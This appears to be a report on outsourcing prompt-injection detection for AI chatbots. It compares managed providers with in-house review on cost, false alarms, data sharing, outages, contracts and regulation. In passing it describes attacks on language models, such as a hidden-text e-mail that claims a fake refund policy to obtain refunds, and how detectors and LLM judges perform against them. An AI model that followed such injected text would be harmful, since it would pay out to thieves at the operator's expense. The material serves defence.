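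SecureIQLab, a testing lab, tested twelve gateways that protect websites. Nine stopped every prompt injection, and the worst stopped 35%. Since most of the products scored perfectly, the test was probably too easy to tell them apart. On 1,452 harmless web requests, the gateways raised between 0 and 275 false alarms (18.9%). But the lab had only 35 harmless requests meant for language models, which it scored separately. A gateway that flagged none of those could still have a false-alarm rate of about 8% on such requests.

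The lab announced a more relevant test in *Up to 20 AI Firewall Vendors Face First Independent Security Validation* (2026). It said that claims about AI firewalls had so far relied on self-reported testing, though a testing lab has an interest in saying so. The planned test has 32 scenarios, eight of which check for false alarms on harmless inputs such as quoted malicious text and messages in several languages. Products also lose marks if they block an attack without logging it, because the customer then can't investigate. The lab aimed to publish results in August 2026.

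### What a provider gains from many customers

An attacker with a working injection may send it to many shops. Each shop sees one strange e-mail, but a provider that serves them all can compare the copies. Suppose the attack hits 20 of the provider's customers and each independently has a 10% chance of noticing the loss within a day. The chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If that customer reports it, the provider can search its other customers' inputs for the same text and block it the next time.

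Pooling works only if the 20 customers can notice an attack independently. If they all rely on the same detector and it scores the text as harmless, having more customers doesn't help. The useful information comes from outside the detector, for example from an accountant who finds a refund without a photo. Attackers can also reword the injection for each target, so pooling is most useful against standard texts, stolen cards and network addresses that they reuse.

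The sellers describe this advantage differently. Cloudflare says that its network handles traffic from roughly 20% of the web, but only that it is "continuously exploring" how to use this to spot new attack patterns before they reach other customers. CrowdStrike goes further on its web page for *Falcon Complete*, claiming that every investigation improves detection across its platform. Neither company says how many attacks it catches this way that a single customer would have missed.

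A gateway can also combine the injection score with other information the provider has about a request. One of Cloudflare's example rules blocks a prompt only if it looks like an injection and probably comes from a bot. This should reduce false alarms, but it would let through an injection that a person types by hand.

A managed detection service also lets organisations share the cost of night cover. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one analyst on duty at all times takes more than four full-time employees, before holidays and sickness. In an organisation with two alerts a night, the night analyst would mostly be waiting. SANS's *Practical Security Considerations for Managed Service Provider On-Premise Equipment* (2015) noted that many organisations don't have the staff for round-the-clock monitoring. One analyst at a provider can cover many organisations with few alerts, as long as they don't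 all need help on the same night. Pooled data helps most when an attack hits all of them at once, but that is also when the analysts are busiest.

### What a provider doesn't know about its customer

A provider has examples of attacks from many places but may know little about what is normal for a particular customer. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) measured how much this can matter by running detectors on harmless tool outputs, the data that an agent gets back when it looks something up. ProtectAI's classifier flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of e-mails, but 30.1% of the tool outputs in one simulated environment and 66.9% in another. In the first environment, its false alarms would have stopped 69.1% of the agent's tasks. The flagged outputs contained no instructions, and one was a confirmation about a password.

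A provider that had tested this classifier only on e-mails could honestly promise the shop few false alarms, but the chatbot would then stop working whenever it looked up an order. Not every detector has this problem. One flagged none of the tool outputs in the first environment and 0.7% in the second. Detectors that raised many false alarms in one environment also tended to do so in the other. A provider could therefore learn from its existing customers which detectors to avoid for tool outputs, though the shop would still need to measure the false alarm rate on its own tool outputs.

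Business context is harder to transfer. When the coffee-machine e-mail claims that the refund policy has changed, an analyst at the provider may not know whether it has. If the shop did change its policy on Friday, honest customers will quote the new one all weekend, and the analyst may hold their messages. The shop can help by giving the provider its current policy, a list of planned changes and the name of someone to call. The analyst also needs the order record to tell a thief from a customer with an unusual complaint, so the shop has to share more data to get better triage.

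An outside firm usually can't use the model's activations either. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compared a probe on a model's activations with an LLM judge that read only the text. At a false-positive rate of 3.5%, the probe caught 68.2% of indirect injections and the judge caught 46.0%. In the shop's case, only the company that hosts the chatbot's model could use such a probe.

The same study found that the judge's results depended heavily on its prompt. Across four versions, the judge caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections. When told to act as a security analyst, it caught 93% but also flagged 91.1% of the harmless e-mails in one collection. If a provider rewrote its judge's prompt, the customer might notice only that more of its mail was being held.

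### Where a customer's e-mail goes

Cloudflare's gateway would not receive the coffee-machine e-mail, which arrives through the mail server. If the shop instead used a networked detector and a staffed service, the message would travel as follows:

1. The shop's mail software receives the e-mail and converts it to text, including the white letters.
2. The shop sends the text and its origin to the detector's provider.
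3. The provider returns a score and may keep a copy of the text in its own logs.
4. The score is above the threshold, so the shop holds the e-mail and sends an alert to the staffed service.
5. An analyst reads the e-mail and perhaps the customer's earlier messages and orders.
6. The analyst labels it an attack, and the provider may use the text and the label to improve detection for other customers.

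Almost all the e-mails that leave the shop in step 2 are harmless, but many contain personal details, and several companies may end up with copies. With a service built like Cybanetix's, the shop would have to ask which data goes to each of the four software suppliers, in which countries they store it and for how long. A gateway can expose even more, because the provider's servers decrypt visitors' requests and handle everything they submit, including passwords.

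Under UK and EU data-protection law, the shop remains responsible for its customers' data, and a provider that processes it on the shop's behalf has to follow the shop's instructions. Using the shop's e-mails to protect the provider's other customers is a separate purpose. The shop should find out whether the provider does this before sending any e-mails, because it is difficult to remove an e-mail's influence from a detector trained on it. Pooled detection depends on some of the provider's customers sharing data, though a shop that refuses may still benefit from what others contribute.

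The shop can send the provider less data. It could replace names and account numbers with placeholders before step 2, but this may remove evidence, such as the thief's bank account appearing in five different customers' e-mails. Using the same placeholder for an account each time would keep that pattern. The shop could also run a simple check of its own and send only the most suspicious 5% of messages, but the provider then could not catch an attack that the check scored as harmless.

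An attacker who stole a provider's log of the bank's payments, with their feature values and fraud scores, could use it to train a copy of the fraud model without sending the bank any test payments. A device that the provider installs on the customer's network can also give attackers a way in, as SANS warned. Monitoring software with access to every mailbox deserves the same caution.

### What happens when the provider breaks down

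A gateway in the request path can take the customer's site down if it fails. This happened to Cloudflare's customers on 18 November 2025, in what the company called its worst outage since 2019 (Cloudflare, 2025). The fault was in Cloudflare's bot detection, not its prompt-injection detector, and no attacker was involved.

Cloudflare's bot detector uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a program. The model needs a file that lists its features, which Cloudflare rebuilds every few minutes and sends to its whole network. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the access permissions in the database behind the file. The query that built the file didn't specify a database, so it began to return duplicate entries. The model normally used about 60 features, and the proxy software had a limit of 200. The duplicates pushed the file over that limit, and the software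 crashed.

Websites behind Cloudflare began returning errors at about 11:20. ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet services from outside, observed the failures from about 11:30. At first only part of the database had the new permissions, so good and bad files alternated and the network kept recovering and failing. This made Cloudflare's engineers suspect an attack. The engineers put back an old version of the file, most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30, and everything was working by 17:06.

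Customers on an older version of the proxy got no errors, but the bot detector gave every request a score of zero. Customers with rules against low bot scores therefore blocked real people. Cloudflare's example rule blocks a prompt if its injection score is below 30 and its bot score is below 20. With every bot score at zero, the second condition is always met, so the rule would block anyone whose message looks somewhat like an injection. The chatbot would still be running, so the shop might not notice for hours that it was refusing honest customers.

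Many customers couldn't have switched off such a rule either. Cloudflare's control panel was mostly working, but its login page relied on another Cloudflare product that had failed, so most people who weren't already logged in couldn't get in. A shop that wants the option of bypassing its gateway therefore needs a way to do it without the provider's login, and has to decide in advance which chatbot functions it would leave running unprotected.

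Cloudflare distributes the file quickly because attackers change their tactics quickly, but that speed also let one bad file reach the whole network within minutes. Cloudflare has since promised to check the files it generates as strictly as it checks input from users, and to add more switches for turning features off globally. ThousandEyes notes that Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December. Releasing each update to a small part of the network first would limit the damage from a bad one, but would leave the other customers exposed to a new attack for a little longer.

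A networked detector creates a milder dependence, because the shop's own software decides what to do when no score arrives. At 100,000 messages a month, a three-hour outage would leave about 400 messages waiting, which is tolerable for e-mail but not for chat. A staffed service that works alongside the traffic can fail unnoticed, because a lack of alerts could mean either a broken connection or a quiet night. To detect such a failure, the shop could send itself a known, harmless test injection every day and check that the provider's analysts call.

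## When should detection be handed over, and what should stay in-house?

Organisations often hire a provider because their own detector raises too many false alarms. Hiring a provider doesn't change how many attackers target their systems, so the base rate stays the same. The provider can help only if its detector has a higher ratio of recall to false-positive rate (*r*/*f*) on their traffic, if it triages alerts more cheaply, or if it responds to real attacks sooner.

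A provider that does none of these only changes who reviews the false alarms. If 13 in 14 alerts were false before, the same share will be false afterwards, and the provider's analysts will get as tired of them as the customer's staff did. If the only gain is a better detector, the customer can usually buy the detector without the analysts.

### What a small organisation would pay

Suppose a small organisation has a support chatbot that receives 20,000 inputs a day. As in the earlier example of a million inputs, one in a thousand is an attack, recall is 95% and the false-positive rate is 1.27%. The detector flags 19 of the 20 attacks and about 254 harmless inputs. At three minutes each, these 273 alerts take nearly 14 hours to triage.

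If the alerts can wait, handling them takes 95 hours a week, or about three people working 35 hours each. If someone has to be on duty at all times, the organisation must cover 168 hours a week. That takes about five people at 35 hours each, or nearly six if each works 44 weeks a year.

*From Hype to ROI* puts the full cost of an entry-level analyst in the United States at about $59.40 an hour, including overheads of 43% on top of the wage. At an assumed $1.33 to the pound, that is roughly £45. British wages may be lower, which would reduce the figures below in proportion. The annual cost of doing the work in-house is then

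in-house cost = £45 × (triage hours or hours of cover, whichever is larger)

This gives £224,000 a year if the alerts can wait and £394,000 if one person is always on duty, excluding software and managers.

If the organisation still spent ten hours a week managing the provider and answering its questions, that time would cost about £23,000 a year. The highest fee worth paying would then be about £16,700 a month if the alerts can wait, or £30,900 a month for round-the-clock cover.

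A provider may find it hard to charge less than the break-even fee for round-the-clock cover. If it pays the same wages and also needs three minutes per alert, its analysts' time alone costs £224,000 a year. The break-even fee is only 1.7 times that, and it also has to cover idle time, software, managers and profit. The margin is small because an in-house analyst would already be busy 57% of the time, which leaves little idle time for a provider to save.

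### Why alerts should be cut first

The organisation could instead check only proposed refunds. Suppose, as with the shop, that 4% of inputs, including 80% of attacks, lead the chatbot to propose a refund. The detector then checks 800 proposals a day, 16 of them caused by attacks, and raises about 25 alerts.

| | All inputs | Proposed refunds only |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts a day | 273 | 25 |
| Precision | 7% | 60% |
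| Triage a day | 13.6 hours | 1.3 hours |
| In-house cost a year if alerts can wait | £224,000 | £21,000 |
| In-house cost a year with one person always on duty | £394,000 | £394,000 |
| Break-even monthly fee if alerts can wait | £16,700 | None |
| Break-even monthly fee for round-the-clock cover | £30,900 | £30,900 |

A provider isn't worth hiring at any fee if the remaining alerts can wait, because managing the provider would cost more than triaging the alerts in-house. It becomes much more attractive if they can't wait, because in-house analysts would have to be on duty around the clock and would be idle for almost 23 hours a day. A provider's analysts can spend that time on other customers' alerts, so it could charge up to 18 times the cost of the time they spend on these alerts and still be cheaper.

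Suppose the provider charges three times the cost of that time. Its annual fee would be about £672,000 for alerts on all inputs, far more than an in-house rota costs, but only £62,000 for alerts on refunds. A staffed service is therefore best for alerts that are few and urgent, and a poor fit for organisations that outsource because they have too many false alarms. This would hold even if the detector did worse on refund requests than on other messages. With a false-positive rate of 5% on refunds, triage would still take less than three hours a day.

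Other ways of cutting alerts can let more attacks through. The second check described earlier, which confirms 90% of real attacks and 5% of false alarms, would leave about 30 alerts a day. It would save £547 a day in triage but miss 1.9 more attacks a day, so it would save money overall only if a missed attack costs less than about £290. It would lose money at £500 per missed attack but save money if refunds were limited to £30. The organisation should therefore lower the refund limit before it tightens the detector.

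For the same reason, Ndichu and colleagues recommend judging an alert filter by how much it shortens the queue at a fixed share of missed attacks. They also recommend testing it on alerts that arrived later than its training data, because a filter that works on older alerts may not work on newer ones.

Some organisations will want a language model to do the triage. In simulations of security centres, *From Hype to ROI* found that this lost money in most configurations. It paid off only with very accurate models accessed over a network, and only when the initial investment and the uncertainty were low. When an organisation hosted the model itself, the hardware cost more than the analysts' time it saved at typical alert volumes. An organisation with 25 alerts a day therefore has little reason to buy hardware to run a triage model.

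### The best case for each arrangement

People who review alerts in-house can often get the system changed. An employee who sees three fake policy changes in a week can ask for a lower refund limit the same day. In-house staff also know the real policy, and customers' messages stay with one company. The organisation bears the losses from missed attacks, so it has good reason to look for them. But keeping a rota filled is difficult. *From Hype to ROI* cites a finding that 70% of analysts with under five years' experience leave within three years. At that rate, a team of five junior analysts would lose more than one a year.

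A provider can cope with staff departures more easily because it has more people. TechTarget's *Cybersecurity outsourcing* adds that providers' analysts handle far more alerts and breaches than a typical in-house team, and that providers can employ specialists who wouldn't have enough to do at one company. A provider can also respond faster. An attacker who collects a £30 refund every minute from 11 p.m. until staff arrive at 8 a.m. takes £16,200. A provider that stops the attack within 15 minutes limits the loss to £450.

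That speed is least certain when many customers need help at once. TechTarget warns that a stretched provider may be more responsive to its larger customers. Customers of the same provider also have linked risks, because an attacker who breaks into the provider may be able to reach them all. *Information Security Outsourcing with System Interdependency and Mandatory Security Requirement* (Hui, Hui and Yue, 2012) models these linked risks. In the model, a compulsory security standard makes the provider work harder but also encourages it to take on more clients, so the standard could leave more companies dependent on one firm.

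Few organisations outsource everything, according to TechTarget. Most keep senior staff for strategic work and pay a provider for routine monitoring. For an AI system, the provider can sensibly supply the detector and watch urgent alerts at night, while the customer sets the limits on the system and judges cases that depend on the customer's own policies.

When a provider detects attacks but the customer has to respond, the customer can fail to act on an alert. *Bilateral Liability-Based Contracts in Information Security Outsourcing* (Hui, Ke and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the 2013 attack on the American retailer Target. Its supplier FireEye apparently detected the attack and alerted Target, but Target didn't act. It lost more than 100 million customer records, at a cost of $148 million. To reduce this risk, a customer can authorise the provider in advance to take a few reversible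 actions without waiting for a response, such as suspending automatic refunds until morning.

### Seven factors and three organisations

| Factor | Favours in-house work | Favours a provider |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of alerts | Enough to keep analysts busy, or so few that an employee can review them between other tasks | Few, but too urgent for that employee |
| Hours of cover | Alerts can wait until morning | Losses grow while nobody is watching |
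| Skills | Staff can already test detectors and label attacks | Nobody has experience of attacks |
| Data sensitivity | Messages contain private details that the operator can't mask | The provider can work with masked text or metadata |
| Latency | The system must decide within milliseconds | Seconds or minutes are enough |
| Access to internals | The operator hosts the model and can run a probe on it | The operator rents the model |
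| Cost of a missed attack | High enough to pay for a dedicated team | High enough to need cover, but not a whole team |

Latency and access to internals can rule out an arrangement, while volume and hours of cover mostly affect its price. Skills are harder to judge, because an organisation that lacks the skills to test a detector also can't test a provider. It may need to pay an independent tester for a few days' work before signing a contract.

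The bank should score payments itself. It has only about 60 milliseconds to spare for a check, it hosts its own model, and its logs would help a thief copy that model. If it already has fraud staff on duty at night and enough alerts to keep them busy, using a provider would save little idle staff time. The bank knows less about fraud at other banks, so it could buy lists of stolen cards and suspicious devices. It could also pay outsiders to attack the model every few months.

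The shop should buy a detector but review the alerts itself. It can't see inside its rented model, and it has nobody to build a detector. If it checks only the 4,000 refunds that its chatbot proposes each month, it gets about 111 alerts, which take less than six hours to review. Someone on the refunds team can do this and knows the policy better than an outside analyst.

At night, the shop can hold larger refunds until morning and cap the total that the chatbot pays out. With a cap of £600 a night, an attacker who gets £30 a minute reaches the limit after 20 minutes. The shop would need a staffed service only if the chatbot could do something urgent at night that a cap doesn't cover, such as changing the delivery addresses on valuable orders.

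A small charity that gives debt advice through a website chatbot might receive 200 messages a day and have no security staff. At the error rates above, it would get about three alerts a day, which would take about an hour a week to triage. Managing a staffed service could take longer than that. People also tell the chatbot about their illnesses and debts, so the charity should limit how many companies receive the messages.

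The charity's best protection is to let the chatbot answer from approved pages but not send e-mails or open case files. It can then switch on whatever detector its model supplier offers and have one employee read the alerts. The charity probably can't judge how well that detector works, but it could share the cost of an independent test with similar charities.

### Why a provider may not look for its own mistakes

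The same provider may sell a gateway that blocks injections and a service that looks for the ones that got through. *Outsourcing Information Security* (Cezar, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, 2014) models this kind of arrangement. In their model, neither the customer nor the provider can see perfectly whether prevention has worked, so someone has to search for breaches. A provider responsible for both tasks has a significantly weaker incentive to search, because it may, for example, have to pay for each breach that comes to light.

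Some security experts recommend hiring a second provider for detection. Cezar and colleagues found that this reduces the problem but can still give a worse overall result, because it creates new conflicts of interest between the customer and the two providers and loses the benefit of having one firm do both blocking and detection. In the shop's case, the firm that blocks injections knows which attacks nearly got through, and a separate detection firm would have to find that out itself.

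They therefore propose a third contract, which does better than both in several respects. G5 Cybersecurity's *Want Better Security?* summarises what appears to be an early version of the work, from a 2010 workshop. In one variant, the provider pays a penalty for a breach but receives a reward if it is the one to reveal the breach.

A simplified calculation shows how large the reward needs to be. Let *P* be the penalty, *R* the reward and *q* the chance that the breach comes to light even if the provider stays silent. Silence costs the provider *qP* on average, and reporting costs *P* − *R*. Reporting is therefore cheaper when

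*R* > (1 − *q*)*P*

The reward also has to be smaller than the penalty, or the provider would profit from breaches. With a penalty of £10,000 and a 40% chance of discovery, the reward should be between £6,000 and £10,000. At £7,000, reporting costs the provider £3,000, while silence costs it £4,000 on average. The £1,000 difference has to cover the cost of searching, so the customer may need to offer more.

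Ding and Yurcik's *A Game Theoretic Economics Framework to understanding the Information Security outsourcing Market* addresses the more general problem that customers can't see how hard a provider works, so the provider can save money by doing less than it promised. Ding and Yurcik show that payment should therefore depend on performance in each period, whereas a constant fee would be best if customers could see the provider's effort.

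Real contracts have often done this only weakly. Hui and colleagues surveyed the terms of eight providers and found that they usually compensated customers by refunding part of the fee. For several services, Dell SecureWorks refunded a thirtieth of the monthly charge. CenturyLink refunded two days' charges, and BT at most half a month's. IBM's premium service was an exception and paid an amount agreed in advance. The survey is at least seven years old, so current terms may be better.

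If the penalty for each proven failure is a thirtieth of a £6,000 monthly fee, the provider loses £200 per failure. If it could save £1,000 a month by reviewing alerts less carefully, the customer would have to prove five failures a month to cancel out the saving. *When Being Hot Is Not Cool*, a study of how to monitor suspicious users, found that penalties set as a percentage of the monthly fee don't give the best result for society, but a contract based on rewards can.

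Making the provider pay the whole loss has the opposite drawback, because the customer then has little reason to be careful. Economists call it *double moral hazard* when both sides can secretly do less than they should. *Contracting Information Security in the Presence of Double Moral Hazard* shows that an ordinary refund contract can't solve it. The paper proposes an alternative in which, as Hui and colleagues describe it, the provider pays third parties after a breach. Both sides then have a reason to prevent breaches, because the provider still has to pay and the customer receives nothing. None of the surveyed contracts worked this way, and such a contract would be hard to negotiate.

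Hui and colleagues compared two simpler designs. In one, compensation rises with the customer's effort. In the other, the provider pays only if the customer's effort was above an agreed minimum. Both can lead each side to make the right effort if an investigator can check afterwards what the customer did. The agreed minimum worked better when investigators made mistakes or the provider's liability was limited, and it requires only a yes-or-no judgement. The shop's minimum might be to keep its refund limit in place, send every outside e-mail to the detector and answer the provider's calls within an hour.

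These findings come from mathematical models of ordinary security services, in which both sides know the costs and act in their own interest. They are good reasons to pay for results and to state what the customer must do, but a shop can't use them to work out how large its penalties or rewards should be.

### What the customer can't hand over

According to Compliance Week's *Cybersecurity terms in third party contracts*, regulators across industries tell companies that they can outsource operations but not responsibility. If the shop's chatbot leaks customers' addresses, the customers and the data-protection regulator will hold the shop responsible, even if a provider missed the alert.

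The customer should also keep control of what the AI system may do, because limits still work when detection fails. Sotiropoulos suggests that chatbot teams list every integration with its permissions and ask a security specialist what harm each could cause. The provider can supply the specialist, but only the customer can decide whether a feature such as fast refunds is worth the risk.

Labelled examples are worth keeping in-house. When an analyst marks a message as an attack or a false alarm, the customer can use that label to test its current provider and the next one. If the provider has the only copy, a customer who leaves has to start collecting labels again.

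Severe responses, such as closing an account or reporting someone to the police, also need the customer's approval, since an outside analyst rarely knows enough about the person. Sotiropoulos tells fraud-detection teams to consider the limits that UK data-protection law places on automated decisions. A bank must stay within those limits whether its own software or a provider's blocks the account.

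A purchased detector is an external component, so provision 2.4 of the UK's voluntary Code requires a check of its AI-specific risks. Under provision 2.7, anyone who chooses an external provider shall carry out due diligence and should ensure that the provider follows the Code. Sotiropoulos advises customers to ask the provider for evidence that it does. A small organisation that gets none can review the provider's documentation and record what it finds.

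Under Provision 3.3, when an outside party is responsible for AI security risks in an organisation's infrastructure, the operator should get assurance that this party can deal with them. A certificate may show that a provider has good procedures, but the shop can find out whether the provider's detector recognises fake refund policies only by testing it on the shop's own messages.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) gives similar advice in guidance published with agencies from the UK, the US and several other countries and updated in March 2026. The guidance tells organisations to write into their contracts the security requirements and who is responsible for what, and to ensure that suppliers report incidents as soon as they discover them. It also tells organisations to find out which suppliers can access their data, how they use it and whether it goes abroad.

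The EU's AI Act places its main duties on the company that develops an AI system (the *provider*) and the organisation that uses it (the *deployer*). A managed detection firm is usually neither for its customer's chatbot, so hiring one doesn't transfer the duties. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attacks. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make the model err.

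Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the developer's instructions, have competent people oversee the system, monitor how it works and report serious incidents. They must also keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, so a deployer whose provider stores those logs needs a contract that requires the provider to keep them that long.

These two articles probably don't apply to the bank's fraud model or the shop's chatbot. The Act's high-risk category for credit scoring excludes fraud detection, and answering customers' questions about refunds isn't on the high-risk list. The same chatbot would probably be high-risk if it screened job applicants. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the start dates for the high-risk duties have moved to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August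 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Other EU rules cover detection firms and the banks that hire them. Regulation 2025/37 allows the EU to create certification schemes for managed security services. It doesn't certify anyone, so a buyer should ask a provider that claims to be certified which scheme it means. The NIS2 directive requires medium-sized and large providers of these services to manage their own security risks and report significant incidents, with a first warning to the authorities within 24 hours. The DORA regulation leaves EU banks fully responsible for what they outsource and requires contract terms on matters such as service levels and termination.

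### Contract terms that a customer can test

A customer cannot enforce a promise of "industry-leading detection." The terms below are more useful because the customer can check each one without waiting for a serious attack. The numbers are starting points for negotiation.

| Subject | What the provider promises | How the customer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | At a threshold that flags at most 0.1% of the customer's harmless messages, the detector catches at least 80 of 100 planted attacks | Plant new attacks in copies of its own e-mails every quarter |
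| Detector changes | 14 days' notice of a new version, threshold or judge prompt, and same-day notice of emergency updates | Score the same test messages again after each change |
| Logs | The customer can export every score and detector version, including those for unflagged messages | Export a random day and trace ten messages |
| Response time | Within 15 minutes of an urgent alert, an analyst takes an agreed action | Send test attacks at night and at weekends |
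| Missed attacks | The provider reports any it finds, and receives a reward for each | Compare its reports with refunds that accountants later question |
| Exit | The provider returns labels, rules and logs, deletes its copies and helps for three months | Run the system without the provider for an hour each quarter |

For the recall test, the customer can set the threshold during a silent test and freeze it before planting the attacks. A hundred attacks are enough to tell a good detector from a mediocre one. A detector that catches 90% of such attacks would fail about once in a thousand tries, while one that catches 70% would pass less than 2% of the time. The test can't distinguish a detector that catches 80% from one that catches 85%, so a difference of a few attacks isn't worth disputing.

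Planted attacks also help with the problem, raised by Ding and Yurcik, that the customer can't see the provider's effort. If serious attacks succeed once a year, a bonus or penalty based on them depends mostly on luck. Ten planted attacks a month give the customer 120 results a year to base payments on. The customer has to keep changing the wording of these attacks, or the provider could learn to recognise them. It should also send the attacks through an account whose refunds can't reach a real bank account.

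The contract should also state what the provider owes if it fails to raise an alert. ISG's *Navigating Service Provider Liability in Managed Security Services Agreements* explains that contracts traditionally treat this as poor service rather than a breach of data security, so a lower limit on damages applies and the customer can't claim for indirect losses. If the shop misses a legal deadline for reporting a data leak because its provider didn't alert it, the shop may have to pay the fine itself. Compliance Week recommends assigning liability to whoever controls the monitoring and response, and removing the limits on damages when the provider was negligent.

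A large bank may get such terms, but a shop paying £6,000 a month probably won't. The shop would do better to ask for a contract it can end at a month's notice, and to keep its own labels, test messages and refund limits so it can leave easily.
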